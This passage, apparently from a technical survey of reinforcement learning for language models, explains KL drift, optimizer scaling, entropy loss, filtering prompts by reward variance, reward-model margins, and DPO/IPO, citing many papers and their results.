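The exponential tilt explains why. When rewards are weak relative to β, the tilt raises the average of any other quantity by its covariance with the proxy reward, divided by β. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and gold rewards over the reference policy's responses, and let σ_gold be the standard deviation of the gold reward. The gold gain is then ρ · σ · σ_gold/β. Since the KL is about σ²/(2β²),

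gold gain ≈ ρ · σ_gold · √(2 KL)

The variance of the proxy reward affects how quickly the policy moves, but not how much true quality it gains for a given drift. The proxy's correlation with the gold reward determines that gain. Ranking accuracy roughly approximates this correlation, which is probably why it predicts efficiency better than it predicts speed.

In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama-3.2 models with four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest score of the four on RewardBench, a test of ranking accuracy (65.4, compared with 90.9 for the best), but the highest reward variance for every starting policy. It produced the largest increase in proxy reward, though the gold reward did not rise to match. Which reward model worked best also depended on the starting policy, as expected if variance matters.

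### Why drift starts slowly

At the start of training, the policy and the reference policy are the same, so the KL divergence between them is zero. Because KL can't be negative, this is its minimum, where a smooth function has zero slope. The first small update therefore adds almost no KL, even though individual probabilities change in proportion to the update. Their increases and decreases cancel in the first-order term of the KL.

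The next term is quadratic. *LoGRA* derives it for a single token: if an update changes the token logits by amounts Δz, then at a sampling temperature of 1

KL ≈ ½ · Var(Δz)

This is the variance of the logit changes across tokens, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit gives zero variance, as it should, because the probabilities don't change. The derivation puts the current policy first in the KL, but the reverse order gives the same variance term.

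Take the policy that answers A or B with equal probability, and suppose only A earns a point. Raising A's logit by 0.1 increases the expected reward by 0.025 and produces a KL divergence of 0.00125 nats between the old and new policies. Raising it by 0.2 increases the reward by 0.050 and produces a KL of 0.0050 nats. Doubling the update roughly doubles the gain and quadruples the KL, consistent with the square-root relation.

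The KL penalty has zero slope at the starting policy, so it doesn't affect the first update, however large β is. It affects updates only once the policy has moved. With plain gradient ascent, the update is proportional to the gradient, so multiplying the rewards by 10 makes the first update 10 times as large and its KL about 100 times as large.

Total drift depends on whether successive updates push in the same direction. Ten small updates of equal size produce about 100 times the KL of one update if they all push the same way, but about 10 times if their directions are unrelated, as with random sampling errors. A limit on each update therefore does not determine the total drift, though it can still affect how well training works. *LoGRA* compared several limits while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Accuracy late in training was 71.0% with a KL limit of 0.00015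 nats per token for each update, and 63.4% with a limit ten times larger, which allows updates about 3.2 times as large. Updates of a fixed size with no KL limit gave 70.3%, so a limit is not always necessary. Each figure is an average of only two runs.

### What Adam absorbs

Few developers use plain gradient ascent. Adam, the standard optimizer for this kind of training, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second to get the update. If every gradient is 10 times larger, both the numerator and the denominator grow tenfold, and the update stays the same. Adam therefore cancels out a constant factor on the whole loss, which removes the hundredfold increase in KL after the first step.

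There are minor exceptions. Adam adds a tiny constant to the denominator, which matters when gradients are extremely small. Many training programs also cap the gradient's length before passing it to Adam, and larger rewards reach a fixed cap more often. A change in scale during training also has a temporary effect, because Adam's average of squared gradients adapts slowly. With common settings (decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999), a steady gradient that suddenly grows tenfold produces updates that peak at about five times their former size before they settle.

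Adam rescales the combined gradient of the batch, which already comes mostly from the high-variance prompts, so it does not even out differences between prompts. Its per-weight scaling would help low-variance prompts if each prompt used its own weights, but prompts in a language model share most of their weights. This is why Razin and colleagues found such large effects in 2023 even though they used Adam. If the variance fell by the same factor on every prompt, Adam would undo much of the slowdown. The 2025 time bound does not account for this because it assumes plain gradient ascent in very small steps.

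Multiplying the rewards by 10 without scaling the KL penalty changes the direction of the combined gradient as well as its length, and Adam does not correct for the change in direction. This effect is absent at first, while the penalty's gradient is still zero, and grows as the policy moves away from the reference. Two runs with different reward scales and the same KL coefficient β can therefore look alike early on and diverge later. If β is zero, multiplying the rewards by a constant makes almost no difference at any stage.

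### Loss of entropy

Training also tends to make the policy less random. The usual measure of randomness is entropy, the average of −log π, which is high when many continuations are likely and zero when only one is possible. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, relate the change in entropy to another covariance. If an update shifts each token's logit by a step size η times its advantage A, then approximately

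change in entropy = −η · Cov(log π, A)

Suppose three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If only the most likely token earns a reward of 1, the covariance between log-probability and advantage is 0.31 and entropy falls. If only the least likely token earns it, the covariance is −0.15 and entropy rises. With an ordinary policy gradient, the logit shift is also multiplied by the token's own probability, so the formula uses π · A in place of A. In either case, entropy usually has a nonzero slope at the start of training, while the slope of KL is zero, so entropy can change noticeably before much drift has accumulated. Entropy is still a poor measure of drift, because a policy that swapped the probabilities of the first and third tokens would have the same entropy but a KL of 1.17 nats from the original.

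The result is a first-order approximation for a tabular policy. In a real network, raising one token's logit also changes others. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues derive a more general version in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their version weights each pair of tokens by the overlap between their gradients, and it reduces to a form close to Cui and colleagues' result when different tokens' gradients don't overlap.

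Cui and colleagues tested the formula on a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. The covariance and the drop in entropy followed similar curves, large early in training and smaller later. The covariance stayed positive, so training mostly reinforced outputs that were already likely under the policy. Across 11 models trained without a KL penalty, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps.

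A few tokens have far higher covariance than the rest. In the first training step, the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Cui and colleagues therefore proposed Clip-Cov, which drops a small random selection of high-covariance tokens from the update, and KL-Cov, which applies a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest covariance. For a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6% to 40.4% with Clip-Cov and 40.6% with KL-Cov. For a 32-billion-parameter model, it rose from 45.8% to 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov.

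Later work supports the mechanism more than the claimed benefit. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained one model only on tokens with zero or positive advantages and another only on tokens with zero or negative advantages. The first ended with an entropy of 0.015 and the second with 0.88. This fits the formula, because sampled tokens are usually likely already, and a positive advantage makes them likelier. Clip-Cov also preserved entropy, ending at 0.21 compared with 0.018 for GRPO. But its average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks was 44.96%, about the same as GRPO's 44.99%. Dropping random tokens with positive advantages gave 44.88%, so selecting them by covariance made little difference to accuracy. Clip-Cov did better when the model had 64 attempts at each problem, solving 75.8% compared with 71.3% for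 GRPO.

Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve in which accuracy rises as entropy falls, and concluded that policies gain accuracy by losing entropy. But when Jin and colleagues added an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level, accuracy kept improving while entropy fluctuated around that level. Entropy also depends on factors other than covariance. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that PPO's ratio clipping can raise or lower entropy, depending on whether the lower or upper limit applies. In Jin and colleagues' GRPO runs, increasing the updates per batch from one to four reduced final entropy from 0.118 to 0.018, while average accuracy rose by less than one percentage point.

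Clip-Cov has had mixed results in longer runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training an agent, describes a run in which Clip-Cov kept entropy in a slowly declining band, from about 0.73 to 0.64. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov whose accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and never recovered. Its responses had grown until they hit the length limit, and almost none contained a final answer in the required format. Because nearly every response failed, most updates had no reward variance to learn from.

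## Prompts whose rewards barely vary

A 0-or-1 reward with a success rate of p has variance p(1 − p), which is zero on problems that the policy always or never solves. In GRPO, every response in a group sampled for such a problem gets an advantage of zero, so the reward adds nothing to the update. Other terms in the loss can still change the policy. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a report on training models for operations research, notes that the KL penalty remains active on these groups. An entropy bonus, if the developer uses one, also remains active.

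Updates from other prompts also change the policy's behavior on such a prompt, because the policy uses the same weights for all of them. This change is limited on a problem the policy has mastered, since the first failures bring back the reward variance, but on a problem it never solves, the reward does nothing to oppose the change.

Groups in which every response gets the same reward are common. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports that with 16 responses per prompt, nearly 45% of groups were entirely wrong early in training and about 35% still were at the end. The policy can't solve some of these problems, but it can solve others and failed every time by chance. If each response succeeds independently with probability p, a group of n contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a success rate of 5%, *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026)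 gives this probability as 34% for groups of 8 and 81% for groups of 32.

### How much there is to learn from a prompt

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, offer a theoretical reason to prefer problems of medium difficulty. They consider the KL divergence between the initial and the optimal policy, with the initial policy first. For a 0-or-1 reward it is exactly

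KL(π_ref ‖ π*) = log(1 − p + p · e^(1/β)) − p/β

Multiplied by β, this is the most that training can improve the penalized objective on that prompt. Bae and colleagues expand the expression for large β, drop the terms of order 1/β³ and beyond, and conclude that

KL(π_ref ‖ π*) ≥ p(1 − p)/(2β²)

The right-hand side is highest at a success rate of 50%.

This does not hold as a strict inequality. The right-hand side is the first term of the cumulant expansion, and it overestimates the divergence for every β when the success rate is 50% or more. At 50% and β = 0.1, the true divergence is 4.3 nats and the bound is 12.5.

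The preference for medium difficulty also disappears when the penalty is weak. At β = 0.05, the divergence is 9.3 nats for a problem with a 50% success rate and 16.0 nats for one with a 5% success rate, so there is more to learn from the harder problem. Learning from it is slow, however, because its low reward variance limits the gradient, so the reason to prefer medium difficulty is faster learning.

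### Difficulty filters and dynamic sampling

Bae and colleagues filtered problems by sampling 16 responses to each and keeping only the problems whose share of correct responses fell within set limits, until they had filled a batch of 16 problems. They trained two models with this filter and averaged the scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Problems kept | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
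|---|---|---|
| All | 26.3% | 39.6% |
| Those with mixed results | 27.3% | 39.9% |
| Those with 30% to 70% correct | 30.1% | 41.8% |

With limits of 40% to 60%, the smaller model averaged 29.9%. That run passed the unfiltered run's best validation reward in less than half as many steps, but training took longer overall because filling each batch required many more samples. Sorting the problems by difficulty before training helped less, with averages of 26.3% to 28.4%. A problem's difficulty changes as the policy learns, so difficulty labels assigned before training become outdated.

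Filters that removed only easy problems or only hard ones did worse than no filter, averaging 23.8% to 25.9%. Removing only the all-correct groups lowered the average to 24.2%, which is hard to interpret because those groups contain no differences in correctness to learn from. They could still affect training through separate rewards for format and language, each worth up to as much as a correct answer. Random variation between runs may also explain part of the drop and perhaps some of the gains, especially since one of the five benchmarks has only 30 problems.

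*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) popularized a simpler filter called dynamic sampling. The training code samples 16 responses per problem and discards every group that is all correct or all wrong. It then draws more problems until it has a full batch of 512. Without this step, batches would have contained fewer and fewer useful groups, because the share of problems with only correct responses rose throughout training. Adding dynamic sampling to a 32-billion-parameter run that already included the paper's other changes raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any single change. Total training time hardly changed, because each batch has to wait for its longest responses anyway and the run needed fewer steps.

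*DAPO* uses no KL penalty, so the discarded groups would have contributed nothing to the gradient. Replacing them keeps the expected direction of the update the same and reduces its noise by averaging over a larger number of useful groups. If the loss includes a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, discarding a group also removes those terms for that prompt, which changes the expected direction.

### Measuring the two gradients

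In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained small models as agents on multi-turn tasks such as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They sorted the prompts by reward variance into six equal groups and measured the size of the reward gradient and the regularization gradient (from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus) in each group. The reward gradient grew steadily with variance, as the covariance bound suggests, while the regularization gradient was about the same in all six groups. Regularization therefore accounts for a larger share of the update on low-variance prompts.

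The paper's main text describes the lowest group's reward gradient as nearly vanishing, but a figure caption describes it as substantial and almost free of useful signal. Either description could be correct. Under PPO, a critic that mispredicts the reward produces nonzero advantages even when every response scores the same, and those advantages contain no information about which response is better.

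To test more directly whether variance matters, Wang and colleagues divided the Sokoban prompts into quarters by reward variance and trained a separate model on each. The two high-variance quarters gave success rates of 21.1% and 19.5%, and the two low-variance quarters gave 10.7% and 11.0%. An unfiltered run in the same paper reached 12.9%, so training on either high-variance quarter worked better than training on all the prompts.

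### Template collapse

Wang and colleagues argue that regularization without a reward signal leads to template collapse, in which the model's reasoning still varies between attempts but no longer depends on the prompt. For example, an agent might write many different paragraphs about planning carefully, all of which would fit any puzzle.

Entropy doesn't detect this. If X is the prompt and Z the reasoning, the total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

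H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z|X)

H(Z|X) is the entropy within a prompt, which developers usually monitor. I(X; Z) is the mutual information, or how much one can tell from the reasoning about which prompt produced it. Suppose there are four puzzles and four possible lines of reasoning. If one model always uses a different line for each puzzle, its mutual information is ln 4, about 1.39 nats, and its entropy within a prompt is zero. If a second model uses all four lines equally often on every puzzle, its mutual information is zero and its entropy is 1.39 nats, so a developer who watched only entropy would think the second model was healthier.

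The exact mutual information of long texts is impossible to compute, so Wang and colleagues use a matching test. They compute the probability of each piece of reasoning in a batch under every prompt in that batch, and check whether the prompt that produced it gives the highest value. With 64 prompts, completely generic reasoning would pass 1.6% of the time. In unfiltered runs, accuracy on this test fell before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high.

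Across runs with different settings, the best version of the measure correlated weakly with the success rate (0.39, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy), and some individual runs contradict the trend. In a comparison of filters on Sokoban, the run with the highest success rate, 45%, had only 36% of its reasoning matched to the right prompt. A run that filtered by response length had 91% matched but succeeded 16% of the time.

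The explanation also treats the KL penalty and the entropy bonus as the same kind of pressure, which is doubtful. An entropy bonus directly rewards varied responses to the same prompt, while a KL penalty pulls the policy toward the reference policy, whose reasoning does depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues prove that a policy close enough to the reference has similar mutual information, so the entropy bonus is the more likely cause.

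### Keeping only high-variance prompts

Their remedy is to rank the prompts in each batch by reward variance and keep the highest-ranked ones until those kept account for 90% of the total variance. If eight prompts have variances of 6, 5, 4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the total is 16 and the first three are enough. In one Sokoban run, the filter kept an average of 3.2 of every 8 prompts. The table gives the peak success rates of a 3-billion-parameter model without and with the filter. Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that does not divide by the group's standard deviation.

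| Algorithm | Sokoban | FrozenLake (navigation) | MetaMathQA (mathematics) | Countdown (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 | 92.6 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.9 |
| DAPO | 16.2 → 21.3 | 66.8 → 68.9 | 90.8 → 93.6 | 95.7 → 97.3 |
| GRPO | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 12.1 → 11.7 | 23.2 → 23.8 | 91.2 → 92.6 | 96.5 → 97.9 |

The large gains are mostly on Sokoban, where variance differs widely between prompts. Results there also fluctuate, and another table in the paper lists 23.6% instead of 28.9% for PPO with the same filter strength. The filter cut the time per training step by 26% to 41% because fewer responses went into the gradient calculation.

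Keeping the prompts with the lowest variance gave a success rate of 29%, compared with 44% for keeping the same number with the highest variance. Filtering by entropy or response length barely helped, and training with these filters eventually collapsed.

### When variance misleads

High reward variance can come from luck. If every strategy in a game wins half the time, the variance is 0.25, the maximum for a 0-or-1 reward, so the filter would rank that game first. But no strategy is better than another, so the true gradient is zero and any update is noise.

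Wang and colleagues tested a milder version of this in FrozenLake, where an agent crossing the ice sometimes slips in a random direction. The filter clearly helped with randomness set between 0% and 50%, but its advantage disappeared at 80% to 100%. More samples per prompt would not fix the ranking, since they would only give a more precise estimate of the same misleading variance. A developer would have to separate luck from skill, for instance by replaying the same actions several times.

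A variance filter also has little basis for choosing among prompts when their reward variances are similar. Wang and colleagues suggest checking for this by dividing the standard deviation of the variances across prompts by the mean variance. In two Sokoban settings this ratio was above 1.1 and filtering helped. In a FrozenLake setting it was 0.33, and filtering lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points. Three settings are too few to establish a threshold, but the ratio can be computed from a single batch.

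Small samples also give noisy estimates of a problem's success rate. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, all 16 responses in a group will fail 44% of the time. Discarding such a group loses no reward gradient, because the group had none. Stricter limits, however, discard useful gradients. Under Bae and colleagues' limits of 30% to 70%, a problem with a true success rate of 25% passes the filter only about 37% of the time.

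### What to do with hard prompts

A filter that repeatedly discards hard problems can prevent the policy from ever learning them. Pu and colleagues kept the hard problems and sampled more attempts at each task. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps, using groups of 32 attempts per task. Removing the hardest tasks lowered the test score by 6.0 percentage points, and cutting the group size to 8 lowered it by 16.4. The smaller groups also meant a quarter as much training data, so the 16.4-point drop overstates the effect of group size alone. Each comparison is based on a single run.

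This approach requires many more attempts as the success rate falls. To have an 80% chance of at least one success, a developer needs 32 attempts at a success rate of 5% and about 160 at 1%. One success is also not always enough. *F-GRPO* (2026) points out that a group can contain some correct responses but miss a rarer kind of correct solution, in which case the update moves probability toward the kind that was sampled.

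Another option is to get a gradient from groups in which every response fails. *NGRPO* (2025) adds an imaginary response with the maximum reward when it calculates a group's mean and standard deviation, so every response in such a group gets a negative advantage. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* describes a similar method that replaces the group mean with a small positive baseline when every response fails.

However, pushing down wrong responses provides little information about which responses are correct. Because ∇ log π averages to zero over all responses, its average over wrong responses is −p/(1 − p) times its average over correct ones, where p is the success rate. At a success rate of 5%, pushing down a wrong response moves the policy toward correct ones only a nineteenth as much, on average, as pushing up a correct response with the same weight. At a success rate of zero, the penalty has no effect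 on average, and the policy moves only because of sampling noise.

### Drift late in training

Groups without variance become more common late in training if the policy masters its problems. Pu and colleagues trained on only 90 tasks, using all of them at each of 90 steps. Groups with no successes disappeared within about 10 steps. Later, the average training reward passed 0.99 and most groups had no failures. The hardest tasks kept producing mixed results the longest, which is another reason to keep them.

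In Pu and colleagues' comparison, runs with and without a KL penalty learned almost identically for the first half of training. After about step 70, the entropy of the run without the penalty collapsed to 0.038 and its score on the development tasks stalled at 81.6%. The run with the penalty kept an entropy of 0.217 and reached 87.3%. On the test tasks, removing the penalty lowered the score by 7.0 percentage points. The KL coefficient β was only 0.0001, but a weak penalty can matter when most groups have no reward gradient to oppose it.

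Without the penalty, groups with identical rewards contribute nothing to the update, so the collapse must come from the few groups whose rewards still differ. Adam probably makes this worse, because its rescaling keeps updates fairly large as the reward signal fades. Noise then makes up more of each update, and the updates add up to drift even when their directions are unrelated.

These results complicate the advice to filter out low-variance prompts. On a mastered task, the KL penalty may be the only term that keeps the policy's responses varied, and filtering out a prompt's whole group of responses removes that penalty too. A developer could instead filter only the reward term and apply the penalty to every prompt.

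Training can also avoid the collapse without a KL penalty. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) also concludes that avoiding an early loss of entropy is critical, but its training recipe omits the KL penalty and adjusts entropy directly. Pu and colleagues, whose own run used each task 90 times, suggest that projects with plenty of new problems can do without the penalty because they rarely repeat problems.

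## How reward models acquire their scale and margins

In RLHF, the reward's scale and margins depend on how consistent the preference labels are, how long the reward model trains and which loss it uses.

### From comparisons to scores

The standard way to turn choices between pairs of responses into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. As Lambert explains, it assumes that each response has a hidden positive strength, and that the probability of a judge preferring a response is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If the reward is the logarithm of the strength, this probability depends only on the margin m:

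P = 1/(1 + exp(−m))

Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges prefer the higher-scoring response 73.1% of the time when the margin is 1, 88.1% when it is 2, and 99.3% when it is 5. The Bradley-Terry loss is the average of −log P over the choices in the dataset, where P is the probability the model assigns to each choice.

*From Approximation to Emergence* points out that adding the same number to both scores leaves the margin unchanged, so the zero level is arbitrary for each prompt. Because a score of 3 means nothing by itself, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step for applications that need a probability. In practice, one network scores every prompt, which makes the zero levels somewhat comparable across prompts. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open models, average reward scores rose with the quality ratings that people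 gave to individual responses.

The scale of a reward model's scores reflects how consistently judges prefer one response to another. If a share q of judges prefer response A to response B, the margin that minimizes the expected loss is log(q/(1 − q)). This is 1.10 if 75% of judges prefer A and 2.94 if 95% do. Anything that makes labels less consistent, including tired judges and vague instructions, shrinks the margins even if the responses differ just as much in quality.

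The exponential tilt multiplies the ratio of two responses' probabilities by exp(m/β), which is therefore the judges' odds raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1, this factor is 3 for 75% agreement and 19 for 95%. At β = 0.1, it is about 59,000 and 6 trillion, respectively.

### Margins without a limit

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so every preference in them looks unanimous. If a reward model already ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores makes every label more probable and lowers the loss. The loss on a correctly ranked pair is 0.313 at a margin of 1, 0.127 at 2, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. It never reaches a minimum, so the loss itself does not stop the margins from growing.

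Margins grow more and more slowly during training, because the slope of the loss is 1 − P, which shrinks as the margin grows. If an optimizer adjusted a single margin continuously, starting from zero, the margin would reach 2.2 after 10 units of time, 4.6 after 100 and 6.9 after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in training adds about 2.3 to the margin, which multiplies the tilt's effect by 10 at β = 1 and by 10 billion at β = 0.1. Ranking accuracy does not change if every margin grows in proportion. *Llama 2* trained its reward models for only one epoch, because longer training had led to overfitting.

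Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, traced this growth to the reward model's hidden states, its internal representations of each prompt and response. The model computes a score by multiplying a hidden state by the weights of a final layer. In their experiments, the overall size of those weights stayed close to its starting value of 1, while the distance between the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses kept increasing through the epoch and varied more and more between pairs. They argue that this makes the model overconfident and its scores unreliable on unfamiliar text.

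One paper adds a penalty to the loss equal to the squared average reward of each batch. This penalty fixes the zero level of the rewards but doesn't limit their spread, since a batch with scores of +100 and −100 has an average of zero and incurs no penalty. The paper's explanation for why the penalty works has a gap, because the gradient it gives is that of a different penalty, the average squared reward, which would restrain extreme scores.

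The results are still useful because they include RL. Hong and colleagues used 8-billion-parameter reward models to train a policy with RLOO, a policy-gradient algorithm whose baseline is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. With the penalty in the reward model's loss, the policy's responses were 40% shorter, and its win rate rose by 7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares responses. The reward model's ranking accuracy on complex tasks also rose by more than 5%.

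### Smoothing and recalibration

Label smoothing gives each margin a finite target. If the loss assigns the preferred response a 0.9 probability of winning instead of 1, the margin that minimizes the loss is log 9, or about 2.2. A probability of 0.99 raises it to about 4.6. The drawback is that the target is the same whether the preferred response is barely better or vastly better.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) limits the margins by adding a KL penalty to the reward model's loss. As the preference probability P approaches 1, the penalty's pull grows in proportion to 1/(1 − P), so it is about ten times as strong at 99.9% as at 99%. This guarantees a finite optimum. The guarantee concerns the fit to the preference data, although the paper describes the result as preventing reward model overoptimization. A policy could still exploit a reward model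 that has modest margins but wrong rankings.

Recalibration changes the scale after training. If people agree with the reward model on only 88% of new pairs with a margin of 5, dividing all the scores by 2.5 brings that margin down to 2, where the predicted and actual agreement match. This affects the optimal policy in the same way as multiplying β by 2.5. Since it rescales everything equally, it doesn't correct the score of any particular response that the model overrates. (A sigmoid transform compresses extreme scores more than moderate ones.)

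Smaller margins also have a cost. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the reward model with perfect rankings and compressed scores taught the policy slowly.

### Margins in the loss

The plain loss records which response won but not by how much. Meta's annotators also rated the strength of each preference on a four-point scale, and the *Llama 2* team used these ratings to subtract a required margin from the difference in scores:

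loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected − required margin)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). With a required margin of 3, a pair whose scores differ by 3 has the same loss that a pair with equal scores has under the plain version. The team tested two sets of required margins and measured the helpfulness reward model's accuracy, in percent, for each strength of preference.

| Required margins, strongest preference first | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
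|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The margins improved accuracy only slightly, but they split the scores into a high cluster and a low cluster, especially when the margins were larger. *Llama 2* warns that algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to such changes in the scores. It standardized the scores before PPO, which sets their overall scale but does not merge the two clusters. Because this comparison measured only ranking accuracy, it doesn't show whether the margins helped or harmed the final policy.

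Later projects tried to set margins without human ratings of preference strength. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) argues that a reward model has to learn the distance between responses as well as their order. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) adjusts the required margin according to the reward model's confidence and reports better ranking accuracy and downstream performance. But if that confidence is misplaced, this could widen margins that are already too large.

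*SoliReward* (2025), a project on video generation, instead added pairs that annotators had judged equal. These ties train the reward model to give both videos similar scores. The best videos in a group received larger advantages under the plain Bradley-Terry loss than when the training data included ties, and *SoliReward* attributes overoptimization to these outliers. The algorithm divided rewards by the group's standard deviation, so multiplying every score by a constant would not have changed the advantages. The difference must come from the shape of the score distribution, with a few videos scoring far above the rest. *SoliReward* evaluated the trained video generators as well as the reward models, but it is unclear how well its findings apply to text.

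### Pairs that look alike

The Bradley-Terry loss also builds up margins faster on some pairs than on others. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the gradient for the final layer is the product of two terms:

size of gradient = (1 − P) · ‖h_preferred − h_rejected‖

For each pair of responses, the size of the final layer's gradient is the prediction error multiplied by the distance between the two responses' hidden states. For the rest of the network, the gradient has an upper bound with the same two factors. If a reward model gives equal scores to the two responses within each of two pairs, its error is 0.5 on both pairs. But if the hidden states are ten times as far apart in one pair, the final layer's gradient is ten times as large for that pair.

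Xie and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared pairs with nearly equal errors. On RewardBench, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients. Many of these pairs contain a correct solution and a nearly identical one with a decisive mistake. A refusal and a harmful answer look very different, so the model quickly learns to separate them. The weak gradients on reasoning pairs could produce something like the "flat" reward in the Australian example, which barely separated Canberra from Sydney.

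NormBT, the proposed remedy, divides each pair's loss by the distance between the two responses' hidden states, then multiplies the result by a running average of that distance. The tests used reward models of 2 and 3 billion parameters, each trained on 80,000 pairs. NormBT raised scores on RewardBench's reasoning category by more than 5%. RewardBench measures ranking accuracy, so this gain doesn't show how NormBT affects RL.

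NormBT gives more weight to pairs of similar responses, while Llama 2's margin loss widens the gaps between responses that annotators considered clearly different. Xie and colleagues assume carefully curated data, in which a small difference is often a real mistake. *Llama 2* reports that annotators agreed less often on similar responses, so giving those pairs extra weight could also amplify label noise. NormBT is probably most useful where someone can check which answer is right.

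### Training on the current policy's responses

Hong and colleagues also tested how well reward models score text unlike their training data. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a gold reward model in place of human judges. They trained reward models on responses from 17 language models, then tested them on new prompts, on responses from four other language models, and on both together. The reward models generally agreed less with the gold ranking on responses from the unfamiliar models than on new prompts alone. A policy partway through RL is also an unfamiliar model in this sense, even if its prompts match those in the preference data.

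Meta collected new comparisons in weekly batches, using the latest chat models to write the responses, and trained new reward models as the data came in. This kept the training data close to what the policy wrote, but as the chat models improved, annotators rated a sharply higher share of pairs "negligibly better" or "unsure". The helpfulness reward model ranked 54.7% of these pairs correctly, compared with 80.7% of pairs with a clear winner. Under the Bradley-Terry model, near-even preferences imply margins near zero. A reward model that fits the new data well should therefore give the policy's responses similar scores, which lowers the reward variance and slows further training.

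### When the margin is the drift

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or RL. It uses the exponential tilt in reverse, treating β log(π/π_ref) as the reward. The β log Z term cancels in a comparison of two responses, so the implied margin is

m = β · [log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))]

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. DPO puts this margin into the Bradley-Terry loss and adjusts the policy to minimize it.

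In RLHF, a reward model can develop large margins without any change in the policy, whereas in DPO the margin grows only if the policy changes the relative probabilities of the two responses. At β = 0.1, an implied margin of 2 means that the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's is about 485 million times what it is under the reference policy.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the KL penalty fails when judges always prefer A to B. The Bradley-Terry model then requires an infinite reward margin, so the optimal policy gives B a probability of zero, whatever the value of the penalty coefficient β. This can happen even when the true preference isn't unanimous, because a small sample of labels can be. If 80% of judges prefer A, three independent labels will all favor A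 51% of the time, and a pair with only one label will always appear unanimous.

RLHF has the same problem in principle, because its reward model is trained with the same loss as DPO. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less affected in practice because reward models do not fit the data completely. Stopping the reward model's training early keeps its margins finite, so the KL penalty can still hold the policy close to the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this protection.

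The argument describes the result of training DPO indefinitely. At any finite implied margin, β still determines the gap between the two responses' log-ratios. With a margin of 5, that gap is 10 nats at β = 0.5 and 100 nats at β = 0.05. Early stopping therefore limits drift in DPO too, but the limit depends on both β and the length of training.

### A fixed target margin

Identity preference optimization (IPO), proposed by Azar and colleagues, replaces the unbounded Bradley-Terry reward with a response's probability of beating a response drawn from the policy that generated the data. This probability lies between 0 and 1, so the optimal policy can't change the ratio of two responses' probabilities by more than a factor of exp(1/β). For each pair, the loss is the squared distance between the difference in log-ratios and a target of 1/(2β), which is always a margin of one half in units of reward.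 If the margin exceeds the target, the loss pushes it back down.

Suppose the reference policy gives A and B equal probabilities, and judges always prefer A. DPO's optimum gives A a probability of 100% at every β, while IPO's gives it 51.2% at β = 10, 62.2% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. Azar and colleagues, who did not test language models, also trained policies on three responses with a consistent ranking for 18,000 steps. DPO converged on the top response at every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when β was large.

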